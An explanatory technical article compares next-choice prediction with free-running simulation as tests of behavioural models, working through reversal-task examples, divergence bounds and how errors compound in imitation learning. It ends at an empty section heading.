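# Next-choice prediction and free-running simulation as tests of models of behaviour

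## The two tests and a small worked example

Next-choice prediction and free-running simulation are two ways to test a model of how people, animals or artificial agents choose. In next-choice prediction, a researcher gives the model a real participant's record up to a certain point and checks how much probability the model assigns to the participant's next choice. In free-running simulation, the model makes every choice itself, without a participant's record. After each choice, the task returns an outcome, which the model takes into account in its next choice, until the session ends. The researcher then compares a batch of simulated sessions with the real ones.

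Psychologists and neuroscientists run both tests mostly on learning and decision tasks, where a participant makes dozens or hundreds of choices in a row and each may depend on earlier ones. Engineers encounter the same two tests when they train a system on recorded sequences and then let it continue alone, as with traffic simulators and forecasting networks. The tests can disagree, as when a model predicts next choices well but, running alone, produces sessions unlike those of any participant. This matters less to a shop guessing a customer's next click, which always has the customer's real history, than to a scientist who wants simulated participants to pilot a new experiment and has no history to feed in.

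### What each test measures

A behavioural model is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next choice, given the task and what has happened so far. It can have just one adjustable number, or it can be as large as Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025).

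A trial is one choice with its outcome. A trajectory is the whole sequence of trials in one session, and its horizon is the number of trials in it. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe models as equations that link what an experimenter can observe to "behavior in the immediate future". A behavioural model covers only one step. To produce a trajectory, someone has to apply the model repeatedly and decide at each step what goes into the history of earlier trials. The two tests use the same model with the same parameter values but fill in that history differently.

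The next-choice score is the average negative log-likelihood per trial of the real choices, each predicted from the real history before it. For a trajectory of n trials:

S = −(1/n) · [ln p(c₁ | h₁) + ln p(c₂ | h₂) + … + ln p(cₙ | hₙ)]

In this formula, cₜ is the participant's choice on trial t, hₜ is the real history before that trial, and p(cₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gave to that choice. The logarithm is natural, so the score is in nats. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every real choice would score 0. A probability of 0.9 on the real choice scores 0.105 nats, a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693, and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.303, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Raising e to the power −S converts a score back into a typical probability on each real choice. A score of 0.693 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5, which is what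 coin-flipping achieves between two options.

Wilson and Collins sum the logarithms without dividing by n. They find a model's best parameter values by maximizing that sum, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Logarithms are practical here because the probability of a whole session is a product of many numbers below one, which a computer may round to zero. The average is better for reporting because it puts sessions of different lengths on the same scale.

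Researchers compute this score under recorded-history prediction, in which the model receives the participant's real past choices and outcomes before each trial. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing, and the term covers sampling as well as scoring. For example, a researcher might draw a choice from the model's probabilities on trial 20, discard it, and give the model the participant's real choice before trial 21. The result may look like a simulated session, but the researcher has corrected it with the real record at every step.

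In free-running simulation, the model continues from its own choices, and the participant's choices never correct it. For a simple learning task, Wilson and Collins fix the parameters of the task and the model, draw the first choice from the model's starting probabilities, draw an outcome for that choice, update the probabilities, and repeat until the last trial. They advise analysing the simulated data with the same code as the participants' data. With a language model, the two tests differ in which choices and feedback go into the prompt. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on Centaur in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They began every session with the task instructions and the first stimulus. After each trial, the prediction test appended the participant's choice and its feedback, while the simulation test appended the model's own choice and the feedback for that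 choice.

### Two names that mean opposite things

Free-running simulation has no settled name, and some papers call it "open-loop" while others call it "closed-loop". Binz and colleagues use "open-loop" for simulations in which they feed Centaur's own responses back into it, and Namazova and colleagues follow them. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, uses "closed-loop". Xie replaced the rewards in each participant's recorded history with another participant's and left the real choices in place. Xie describes this as a "teacher-forced, one-step-ahead evaluation" and contrasts it with a "closed-loop rollout", in which the model would have generated the choices too.

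Engineers generally use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" as Xie does. In *UniMM* (2025), a traffic simulation framework, open-loop samples come directly from recorded trajectories, while in closed-loop simulation the driving model runs on its own earlier predictions. *Model- and Layer-Level Closed-Loop Forecasting with SSM-Based Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) splits each forecast into an open-loop phase, where the network processes observed data, and a closed-loop phase, where it generates its own inputs.

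Both usages make some sense. To an engineer, the loop closes when the model's output is connected back to its input. Binz and colleagues don't explain why they chose "open-loop", but the term also describes a controller that runs without correction from measurements, and a free-running model gets no correction from the participant's data.

Other authors don't use the loop terminology. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, write of "predictive performance" and "generative performance". *CogJev* (2026), an evaluation of decision models on cognitive experiments, distinguishes human prediction, where the history is the participant's, from autonomous execution, where it is the model's own. Whatever the label, readers of any published result should check whose choices and whose outcomes were in the history, and how much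 of the history was included. *CogJev* treats complete, summarised, windowed and absent histories as different conditions, and predicting from only the last few trials is a different problem from predicting from all of them.

### A reversal task and three simple models

The standard illustration is the reversal task, in which a participant chooses repeatedly between two options, A and B. At first, choosing A gives a reward 80% of the time, and choosing B 20% of the time. Partway through, the two rates swap without warning. A participant who is learning from the rewards will come to favour A, keep choosing it for a while after the swap, and then switch to B. This delayed switch is the task's behavioural signature, a measurable pattern that the designers built the task to reveal. Namazova and colleagues note that people and animals typically switch several trials after the swap.

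The usual model for such a task combines a learning rule with a choice rule. The learning rule, which goes back to the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, keeps a running value Q for each option. After each trial it moves the value of the chosen option part of the way towards the reward r, which is 1 or 0:

Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α · (r − Q(chosen))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how large that part is. The choice rule, called softmax, turns the values into probabilities:

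p(A) = exp(β · Q(A)) / [exp(β · Q(A)) + exp(β · Q(B))]

At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the higher-valued option more reliably. Palminteri and colleagues call the same kind of learner Q-learning, a name from computer science. The two names describe the same update in a task like this one, where a choice doesn't change the situation for the next choice.

Namazova and colleagues generated data with α = 0.5, β = 2.5 and a starting value of 0.5 for both options. With these settings, the model chooses each option with probability 0.5 on the first trial. If it picks A and gets a reward, the value of A rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability of choosing A on the second trial becomes 0.65. If it then picks A again and gets nothing, the value of A halves to 0.375, and the probability of choosing A drops to 0.42. With a learning rate this high, one unrewarded choice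 is enough to make the model favour B. A lower α gives steadier choices and a slower response to the swap.

The repetition model has one parameter, the fixed probability that it repeats the previous choice rather than switching. It does not use rewards, and it serves as a baseline rather than a proposed account of learning, because people and animals often repeat their choices in these tasks. Xie notes that repeating the last choice can already predict reward-learning data well. Wilson and Collins describe a more graded version, the choice kernel, which keeps a running average of how often the participant has recently picked each option and favours those picked most often.

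Win-stay/lose-switch also has one parameter, P, but it uses rewards. The model repeats its last choice with probability P if that choice was rewarded and switches with probability P if it was not, so its next choice depends only on the last trial.

### The example worked by hand

The example is a session of 100 trials with the swap after trial 50, the layout that Namazova and colleagues used. An idealised person picks the currently better option with probability 0.9 on every trial, independently of earlier trials, and adjusts to the swap instantly. No real person does this, but it keeps the arithmetic exact. On average, this person chooses A on 90% of trials before the swap and 10% after it. The scores below are averages over many such sessions and leave out the first trial, where the repetition model has no earlier choice to repeat.

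A model identical to the person gives probability 0.9 to the actual choice nine times in ten and probability 0.1 once in ten, so its average score is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. No model can do better on average, because nothing in the record predicts the one-in-ten lapses. This best attainable score is called the noise ceiling, even though lower scores are better, and it depends only on how variable the behaviour is. A model that gives each option probability 0.5 scores 0.693.

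The repetition model has one parameter, the probability of repeating the previous choice. This person makes the better choice twice in a row with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the worse choice twice in a row with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the probability of a repeat is 0.82. The exception is trial 51, just after the swap, where it is only 0.18 because the previously better option is now the worse one. Averaged over the 99 pairs of neighbouring trials, the repeat rate is about 0.81, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the parameter. The resulting score is 0.81 × 0.206 + 0.19 × 1.680, or 0.481 nats using unrounded rates. Although the model ignores rewards, its score is more than halfway from that of random guessing to that of a perfect model.

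For comparison, take a reward-following model that picks whichever option is currently better with a fixed probability. With that probability set to 0.9, it would describe the person exactly. But suppose it was fitted to a noisier group that chose the better option on only 65% of trials, then applied unchanged to this person. It now gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.65 on 90% of trials and 0.35 on the other 10%. The score is 0.9 × 0.431 + 0.1 × 1.050 = 0.493, slightly worse than the repetition model's. The gap is small enough that a single session could easily reverse the order, but over many sessions the repetition model scores better.

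The ranking changes once the researcher looks at behaviour over the session. With the real history as input, the repetition model appears to follow the swap, but only because that history contains the person's own choices. Before the swap, the person's last choice was A on 90% of trials, so the model's average probability for A is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.19, or 75%. After the swap, the person's last choice is usually B, and from trial 52 onwards the model's average probability for A is 25%. A plot of these predictions against trial number would show a clear reversal, slightly shallower than the person's and one trial late.

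When the same model, with the same parameter, runs freely from a random first choice, its average rate of choosing A is 50% on every one of the 100 trials. Starting every run on A makes little difference, because the rate falls to 58% by trial 5 and 51% by trial 10. Individual runs consist of streaks that average about 5.4 choices on both A and B. Away from the swap, the person repeats choices at almost the same overall rate, but in streaks of ten on the better option and barely more than one on the worse. With reward probabilities of 80% and 20%, the person would earn a reward on 74% of trials and the free-running repetition model on 50%.

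The reward-following model goes from 65% to 35% whether or not it receives the real history. Its noise setting is wrong, so the reversal is too small, but the timing and direction are right.

This comparison arguably handicaps the reward-following model by fitting it to the wrong people. Win-stay/lose-switch can instead be fitted directly to the idealised person. With rewards at 80% and 20%, the outcome of the last trial points to the better option 80% of the time, whichever option the person chose, because the better one pays 80% of the time and the worse one fails to pay 80% of the time. The person therefore does what the rule recommends on about 74% of trials, and the best value of P is 0.735. The score is 0.578, a good deal worse than the repetition model's 0.481. When it runs freely, however, this model chooses A on 64% of trials before the swap and 36% after it.

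| Model | Next-choice score (nats) | Rate for A with the real history, before and after the swap | Rate for A running freely, before and after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own process | 0.325 | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% |
| Repetition, fitted to this person | 0.481 | 75%, 25% | 50%, 50% |
| Reward-following, fitted to a noisier group | 0.493 | 65%, 35% | 65%, 35% |
| Win-stay/lose-switch, fitted to this person | 0.578 | 64%, 36% | 64%, 36% |
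| Coin-flipping | 0.693 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

The repetition model and the reward-following model are wrong in different ways. The reward-following model has parameter values that reproduce the person's behaviour, and fitting it to more suitable data would find them. The repetition model is misspecified, meaning that no values of its parameters reproduce the process that made the data. More sessions from the same person would make the 0.81 estimate more precise but would not bring the model any closer to reversing.

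### The version that Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin published

Palminteri and colleagues made the same point with a more realistic chooser. Their synthetic participant faced a reversal task with reward rates of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped after 15 trials. It used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, and they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to its values. With a learning rate of 0.1, even 15 outcomes in a row from one option would move that option's estimated value only about four fifths of the way from its starting point to the true reward rate. The participant therefore adapts gradually and imperfectly, much more like a person in a laboratory than the idealised chooser above.

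Palminteri and colleagues fitted win-stay/lose-switch and the repetition model to these choices by maximum likelihood. The repetition model explained the data better, even though rewards have no influence on it. They then simulated both models from scratch with their best-fitting parameters, and the repetition model did not track the rewards or the swap at all. Anyone who had stopped after the model comparison would have concluded that the participant was probably not learning from reward. Palminteri and colleagues knew this was false because they had built the participant themselves.

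They use an analogy with weather forecasting to explain why such a crude rule does well. The rule "tomorrow will be like today" beats chance nearly everywhere because weather changes slowly, and human choices similarly tend to repeat from one trial to the next. But the weather rule does not explain why weather changes, and it cannot produce a plausible year of weather without a fresh observation every morning.

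In their second comparison, they fitted the same noisy data with two other models. One was a standard Q-learning model, which has the right learning rule but lacks the noise in the values. The other was a "response history" model, which bases each choice on a weighted average of recent choices. The Q-learning model accurately reproduced the curve of choice rates before and after the swap. The response-history model did not, but it had the better likelihood.

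The explanation is that noise in the learner's values made neighbouring choices depend on one another more than the rewards alone would have, and the standard Q-learning model missed this dependence entirely. A model built from recent choices can capture some of it without containing anything like the process behind it. The likelihood therefore reflected a real pattern, but not the one the task was meant to expose, and a researcher who looked only at the reversal curve would have missed it. The curves in this second comparison are fits to the recorded data, so the comparison contrasts prediction with free running less directly than the repetition example does. It does show that a model can match the main signature well and still fall short on next-choice prediction.

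Both demonstrations use synthetic data, so the correct answer is known. They show that the two tests can disagree in an ordinary task with ordinary models, but not how often this happens with human participants. Palminteri and colleagues also describe two studies of people in which the tests agreed. In one, participants judged image sequences of varying length, and the researchers tested whether their inconsistency came from noise in the reasoning or noise in the final choice. The two models had the same number of parameters, and the likelihood favoured noisy reasoning. In simulations with noisy reasoning, choice variability grew steadily as the sequences got longer, as it did in the human data, whereas with noise only in the final choice it stayed flat. The other study compared learning from monetary gains with learning from losses, and the model with the better likelihood was also the one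 whose simulations reproduced participants' distorted preferences afterwards. In cases like these, the simulation adds a reason to reject the losing model outright, whereas the likelihood shows only that another model did better.

Palminteri and colleagues tried to count how often researchers ran that second check, using about 300 studies of learning and decision-making published since 2009 in leading journals, among them *Nature*, *Science* and *Neuron*. Most of the studies used computational models. More than half of those picked a winner with a relative criterion, which ranks the candidate models against each other by how well they fit, usually with a penalty for extra parameters. Fewer than 20% simulated their models. Palminteri and colleagues put the share without simulations at up to 82%, though their wording leaves it unclear which studies this percentage is based on. They caution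 that even the studies that simulated the losing models as well as the winner did not necessarily test statistically whether the simulated behaviour matched the real behaviour.

The sample came from their own database of papers, so the percentages are only a rough guide to practice in one area of neuroscience up to 2017. When they first posted the argument in November 2016, as *Computational cognitive neuroscience*, it had the blunter subtitle "Model fitting should not replace model simulation". Two years after the journal version appeared, Wilson and Collins took up the advice in a tutorial, where they recommend simulating every candidate model before fitting any of them to real data, and checking afterwards that the fitted model can account for what participants did.

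## Why a good next-choice score can go with poor simulated trajectories

In the reversal task, the repetition model predicts each choice well but produces poor simulated sessions, even though the next-choice score covers every choice in a session. A model that reaches the noise ceiling on this score must also produce good sessions, but a model that only comes close may not.

### The scores of single choices add up to the score of the session

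The probability of a sequence equals the probability of its first element, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Statisticians call this the chain rule. For a session of n trials with next-choice score S, it gives

ln P(c₁, …, cₙ) = ln p(c₁ | h₁) + ln p(c₂ | h₂) + … + ln p(cₙ | hₙ) = −n · S

Here P is the probability that the model, running freely, makes exactly these choices when the task returns exactly these outcomes. The formula leaves out the outcome probabilities because the task draws outcomes by the same rule for a person and a model, so these probabilities cancel in any comparison of the two. Fitting a model to predict each next step by log loss is therefore the same as fitting it to whole sequences by maximum likelihood, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

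Let S* be the noise ceiling, the score of the real process itself. Averaged over many sessions,

n · (S − S*) = D(real ‖ model)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, one divides the real process's probability for a session by the model's, takes the logarithm, and averages over real sessions. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the two give every possible session the same probability. A model at the noise ceiling therefore produces each kind of session exactly as often as the participants do, behavioural signatures included.

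The divergence is also a sum over trials. If trials are independent, the terms are the single-trial divergences, a standard result that appears in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). If choices depend on earlier choices, each term is the single-trial divergence averaged over the real histories up to that trial. No term involves a history that the model produced.

A good fit also comes with a guarantee about simulation if the real process is among the candidate models. A theorem in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a study of learning by imitation, covers the case where a researcher uses maximum likelihood to pick one of N candidates from m sessions of data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the chosen model's trajectories and the real ones is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/m. Hellinger distance is another measure of how far apart two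 distributions are, and it limits how much the frequency of any yes-or-no feature of a session can differ between them. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 sessions and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 14 percentage points, however long the sessions are.

The condition may not hold. Wilson and Collins warn that human behaviour is always messier than the model and that a researcher's candidate models are unlikely to include the process that produced it.

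### Small shortfalls add up

A model whose loss is 0.01 nats per trial above the noise ceiling looks excellent when coin-flipping gives a loss of 0.693. But over a session of 200 trials, that gap adds up to 200 × 0.01 = 2 nats of divergence.

Total variation distance shows how much 2 nats can mean. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real process and the model give to any one event, such as "switches within ten trials of the swap". It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. If someone receives a single session that is equally likely to come from the person or the model, the best possible guess about its source is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. An appendix to *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists two inequalities that connect TV with the divergence:

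TV ≤ √(D/2)  (Pinsker)

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))  (Bretagnolle–Huber)

Pinsker's inequality is tighter when D is small, but at 2 nats its bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. The other inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) traces to work by Bretagnolle and Huber in 1978, gives a bound of 0.93. So even with a shortfall of only 0.01 nats per trial, a good judge might be able to tell simulated sessions from real ones 96% of the time.

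Both inequalities are upper limits, so 2 nats allow that much separation but don't guarantee it. Suppose a model differs from the idealised person only in picking the better option on 85.2% of trials instead of 90%. The excess is 0.01 nats per trial, or 2 nats over 200 trials. In that many trials the person lapses about 20 times and the model about 30 times, so a judge who counts lapses identifies the source of a session about 85% of the time, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.70. The model still reverses at the right moment, and a researcher who cares about reversals might be quite happy with it.

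Guaranteeing good simulations from the score alone is much harder. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most 0.005 nats per session guarantees that no yes-or-no feature differs in frequency between real and simulated sessions by more than 5 percentage points. Over 200 trials, that is an average of 0.000025 nats per trial. Only a very large dataset could show that a model is this close, and the researcher would also have to know the noise ceiling.

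### Most of the score is noise that no model can predict

The more random a person's choices are, the less a perfect model can outscore random guessing. If someone picks the better option on 60% of trials, the noise ceiling is 0.673 nats per trial, and a perfect model beats guessing by 0.020. If they pick it on 90% of trials, the margin is 0.368.

The same mistake about the mechanism therefore worsens the next-choice score by very different amounts. If a model is right about everything except that it responds to the swap five trials late, the delay worsens its score over a 100-trial session by an average of 0.088 nats per trial for the 90% person and 0.004 for the 60% person. The simulated reversal is five trials late in both cases.

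The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this problem with opinion polls in *3 reasons why you can’t always use predictive performance* (2015). He and a colleague fitted three kinds of regression to 71 survey questions. One let estimates differ between states but used data from all states for each estimate. It was clearly the more sensible model, yet it predicted only slightly better than one that treated all states alike.

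His explanation uses a group in which the true rate of some answer is 40%. The best possible log loss is 0.6730. A model that predicts 41% scores 0.6732, one that predicts 38% scores 0.6739, and one that predicts 44% scores 0.6763. (The post swaps the last two losses.) A pollster would care a good deal about the gap between 38% and 44%, but the two scores differ by only 0.0024.

Suppose a task's characteristic effect is that participants choose the risky option on 43% of trials in one condition and 37% in another. A model that predicts 40% in both conditions misses this effect entirely, but its next-choice score is within 0.002 nats per trial of the score of a model that predicts the exact rates.

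With real participants, researchers have no perfect model against which to measure these differences. Wilson and Collins point out that when choices are partly random, the best achievable likelihood per trial is unknown. A score of 0.68 could come from a nearly complete account of a very noisy person or from a poor account of a more predictable one. Even models that differ greatly in size can score almost alike. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned eight language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on human choices and found that their scores were within 0.028 nats of each other.

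### The real history stands in for the person's hidden state

During a task, a person's choices depend on their beliefs about the options, their level of attention and perhaps a strategy. The experimenter doesn't record these directly, but the person's past choices carry information about them. In recorded-history prediction, the model receives that information as input and doesn't have to generate it.

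The repetition model appeared to reverse only because the person detected the swap. The model's penalty for missing the swap falls almost entirely on trial 51, where it scores 1.41 nats instead of its usual 0.47. Averaged over the session, the extra 0.94 nats add less than 0.01 per trial.

The response-history model of Palminteri and colleagues similarly benefited from access to the learner's past choices when it beat Q-learning on likelihood. Those choices gave information about the learner's hidden state, which included the noise in its values.

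When a person's state rarely changes but is visible in the record on nearly every trial, a model can score well on next-choice prediction with hardly any account of the changes. Reading the state from the record isn't a fault in itself. A model at the noise ceiling uses the record fully and still simulates perfectly, because it also captures how the state changes.

Researchers disagree about how much large models rely on past choices. In 2025, Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, each tested Centaur on four experiments and reported that it keeps most of its accuracy when the prompt contains little besides the participant's choices, or when the task instructions are missing. Oh and Gobet then removed information more selectively from the prompts, using their own, smaller models across 27 experiments. In the most informative test, they kept the participant's choices and the layout of the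 prompt but replaced the specific stimuli and outcomes with generic text. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance.

That is good evidence that these models use more than past choices, but the altered prompts look unlike anything in the training data, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar input. Every test also used recorded histories. A model can predict well by combining the participant's choices with stimuli and feedback, and still be unable to produce a believable sequence of states by itself.

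### Free-running models reach histories the data never contained

The next-choice score averages only over histories that participants produced, so it is unaffected by how strangely a model would behave after any other history. With two options and two possible outcomes, each trial can go four ways, which makes more than a trillion possible histories after 20 trials. A model has to generalise to nearly all of them, but the data provide a check only on those that resemble what participants did.

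*Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents built on language models on 25 interactive psychology tasks, describes a two-way mismatch between the histories in human records and those a model would produce. Replaying a participant's record gives the model a human history on every trial, so the model never has to recover from its own odd choices. An agent acting for itself may make an unusual choice and enter a situation that few or no participants reached, and the replay offers no evidence about what it will do there. Conversely, the record may show that the participant chose option A where the model would almost certainly have chosen B. The model must then predict the next choice from a history it would hardly ever produce.

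Wilson and Collins note that predicting from the participant's past gives results very close to those of a simulation if the model is likely to take much the same path as the participant, but the results can be very different if the paths differ widely. Namazova and colleagues found, for instance, that some free runs of Centaur in the reversal task settled on one option early and kept choosing it after the swap.

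The clearest measurements of this gap come from text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave language models of up to 72 billion parameters the first 128 tokens (word pieces) of Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. At each position they compared the model's log loss on the human continuation, which is the next-choice score applied to text, with the entropy of the model's own continuation, which is its average log loss on text it generated itself. The two would be equal if the model matched human writing exactly.

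The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly along the passage, while the entropy of the generated text rose above it, and the gap widened with length. On prose, larger models did little better than smaller ones. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported the same upward drift in the leading models of its time. Cao, Valiant and Liang explore the explanation that a model occasionally generates a word that was rare in its training data, the word becomes part of its input, and the text that follows gets worse. The comparison with behaviour is only partial, because a two-option task has rare sequences of choices but no rare words.

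Researchers can make the same comparison for a behavioural model by scoring it on both the real sessions and its own simulated ones. Equal scores don't show that the model reproduces the person's behaviour. The repetition model scores 0.481 on both the idealised person's sessions and its own, because maximum likelihood sets its repeat rate equal to the person's, but it never reverses. The reward-following model does reverse on time, yet it scores 0.493 on the person's sessions and 0.647 on its own.

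### A simulator that is random in 99 sessions out of 100

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an extreme example from image modelling. They mix a good model p with a model q that produces only random noise, as 0.01p + 0.99q. The mixture generates noise 99% of the time. But it gives any real image at least one hundredth of the probability that p gives it, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The log-likelihoods of competing models for a small colour image can differ by thousands of nats, so a loss of 4.61 is hardly noticeable.

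The same argument applies to behaviour. Suppose a simulator behaves exactly like the idealised person in 1% of its sessions and flips a coin on every trial in the other 99%. Whatever the participant does, the simulator's score is at most 4.61 nats per session worse than the true process's. Over 200 trials that is at most 0.023 per trial, for a score of about 0.348, which is much better than the repetition model's 0.481.

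The score is this good because the participant's real choices quickly shift the mixture's weight to the part that fits. Before the first trial, the odds on the faithful part are 1 to 99, and the simulator gives the better option a probability of 0.504. Each time the participant picks the better option, the odds on the faithful part grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each lapse multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. On average, a real choice adds 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 to the logarithm of the odds, so the odds become even after about 13 choices (ln 99/0.368 = 12.5). After 25 choices, the weight on the faithful part is typically around 99%. Nearly all of the simulator's penalty comes from these early trials, and after them it predicts almost as well as the faithful part would alone.

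When the simulator runs freely, it has no participant's choices to shift the odds between the two parts of the mixture. By the chain rule, drawing one choice at a time from the mixture gives the same distribution of sessions as picking one part at the start and staying with it, so 99 sessions in 100 are random. The average rate of choosing A across a batch is 50.4% before the swap and 49.6% after it. With the real history as input, the same simulator would show a reversal from about 90% to 10%.

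A researcher who fitted the 1% as a parameter would not end up with this simulator. Maximum likelihood would push the value towards 100%, because the fully faithful version gains 4.6 nats on every session, and ten sessions would give overwhelming evidence for it. The score ranks the two versions correctly, but only if both are compared. When the researcher has only the mixture, its score looks like that of a model with a trivial flaw.

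The contrast is sharper if the simulator is faithful in only 13.5% of its sessions and random in the rest. It then loses at most 2 nats per session, or 0.01 per trial over 200 trials. The model that picks the better option on 85.2% of trials instead of 90% also loses 0.01 per trial. Their next-choice scores are practically the same, even though the second model reverses on time in every session, with a few extra lapses, and the first chooses at random in 86 sessions out of 100.

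The mixture remains useful when the participant's record is always available, and Theis and colleagues make the equivalent point about filling in missing parts of an image. They also show the opposite failure, in which a program that stores real images and plays them back produces convincing samples but gives new images a very poor likelihood. A behavioural simulator that replays stored sessions would do the same with a new participant. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with better likelihoods did produce samples that fooled human observers more often. However, the images were small patches and all the models had been trained to maximise likelihood, so the link might not hold for models built in other ways.

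## When small errors grow over a trajectory and when they do not

When a model runs freely, a mistake on one trial can lead to more mistakes on later ones. Machine-learning researchers call this compounding, and it is the usual explanation when a system copies someone well step by step but drifts away from their behaviour over a long run. Some models make occasional mistakes without drifting. Whether errors grow depends mostly on what happens after a mistake.

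### One slip in a hundred steps

Suppose every step has one right choice, and a model given the real history gets it wrong 1% of the time. Over 100 steps of recorded-history prediction, it makes about one error. Each prediction starts from the real history, so an error at one step doesn't affect the next.

Now let the model run freely, and suppose it never recovers, so that every step after the first slip is wrong too. The model is still on track after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of wrong steps in 100 is

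(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 37.2

A model that can recover from errors does far better. If each wrong step has an even chance of being followed by a correct one, a slip lasts two steps on average, and the expected number of wrong steps in 100 is 1.9.

| Steps | Errors with the real history | Errors running freely, even chance of recovery at each step | Errors running freely, no recovery |
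|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.9 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19.6 | 901 |

If a model can't recover from its errors, the number of wrong steps at first grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies it by 3.7. Growth later slows because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the total number of steps. If the model can recover, the number grows in proportion to the horizon. Even slow recovery is enough for this. A model with only a 5% chance of recovering at each step levels off at being wrong about 17% of the time.

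Next-choice scores cannot distinguish these models because the models make the same predictions from every real history. They differ only in what they do after a slip, and real histories contain no slips. In free-running simulation, each model has a 63% chance of slipping at least once in 100 steps.

### The quadratic bound and recoverability

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out the general version of this calculation for behaviour cloning. In behaviour cloning, engineers train a system to reproduce an expert's recorded choices one step at a time, much as psychologists fit a behavioural model to a participant's record. Let n be the horizon and ε the rate at which the model departs from the expert in situations that the expert reached. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

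expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the expert + n²ε

The bound contains n² because the model has n chances to slip, each with probability ε, and each slip can cause errors on at most n steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the extra loss at the order of min{n, εn²}, since the loss over n steps can't exceed n. For the model with a 1% error rate over 100 steps, εn² is 100, which rules out nothing because there are only 100 steps. The expected number of errors without recovery is 37.

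Quadratic growth does occur in real examples, however. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one that Kääriäinen published in 2006. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, with error rate ε. When it runs on its own output, the expected number of mistakes is

n/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2

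With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, that is about 29. The formula fits a two-symbol sequence in which each error flips the model between right and wrong, so only a second error can undo the first. The repetition model in the reversal task behaves this way because each switch moves it between the better option and the worse one.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong choice can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

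expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the expert + u·n·ε

If the expert can recover within a few steps, as a driver who drifts slightly out of lane can, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to n. If one wrong choice can spoil the rest of the session, as losing the queen usually does in chess, u can be as large as n, and the bound is quadratic again. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* uses almost the same quantity under the name "recoverability parameter".

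By this standard, small errors are less likely to grow in the reversal task, because the reward rates don't depend on earlier choices. A Q-learning model also forgets old outcomes, since each new choice of an option multiplies the influence of its earlier outcomes by 1 − α. Five more choices of the same option reduce the influence of an unlucky outcome to 3% of what it was with a learning rate of 0.5, and only to 59% with a learning rate of 0.1. But an option that the model no longer chooses keeps its last value, so a run of bad luck early in a session can stop the model from choosing the better option for a long time.

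In the linear bound, ε is the error rate in situations that the model reaches on its own, which recorded-history prediction doesn't measure. An engineer working on a driving system can ask the expert what to do in those situations. A participant in a choice experiment can't easily answer the same question, because the history would contain choices that the participant never made. The quantity u describes how well the expert recovers from errors, which doesn't guarantee that the model can recover.

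These results apply to choices that either match the expert's or don't. Errors can grow faster when the output is continuous, such as a steering angle. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) describe settings in which imitation errors grow exponentially with the horizon, and identify stability, the tendency of a system to damp small disturbances, as the key to avoiding this. A deviation that grows by 5% at each step is 131 times its original size after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 5% at each step is less than 1% of its original size.

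### When the real process is among the candidates

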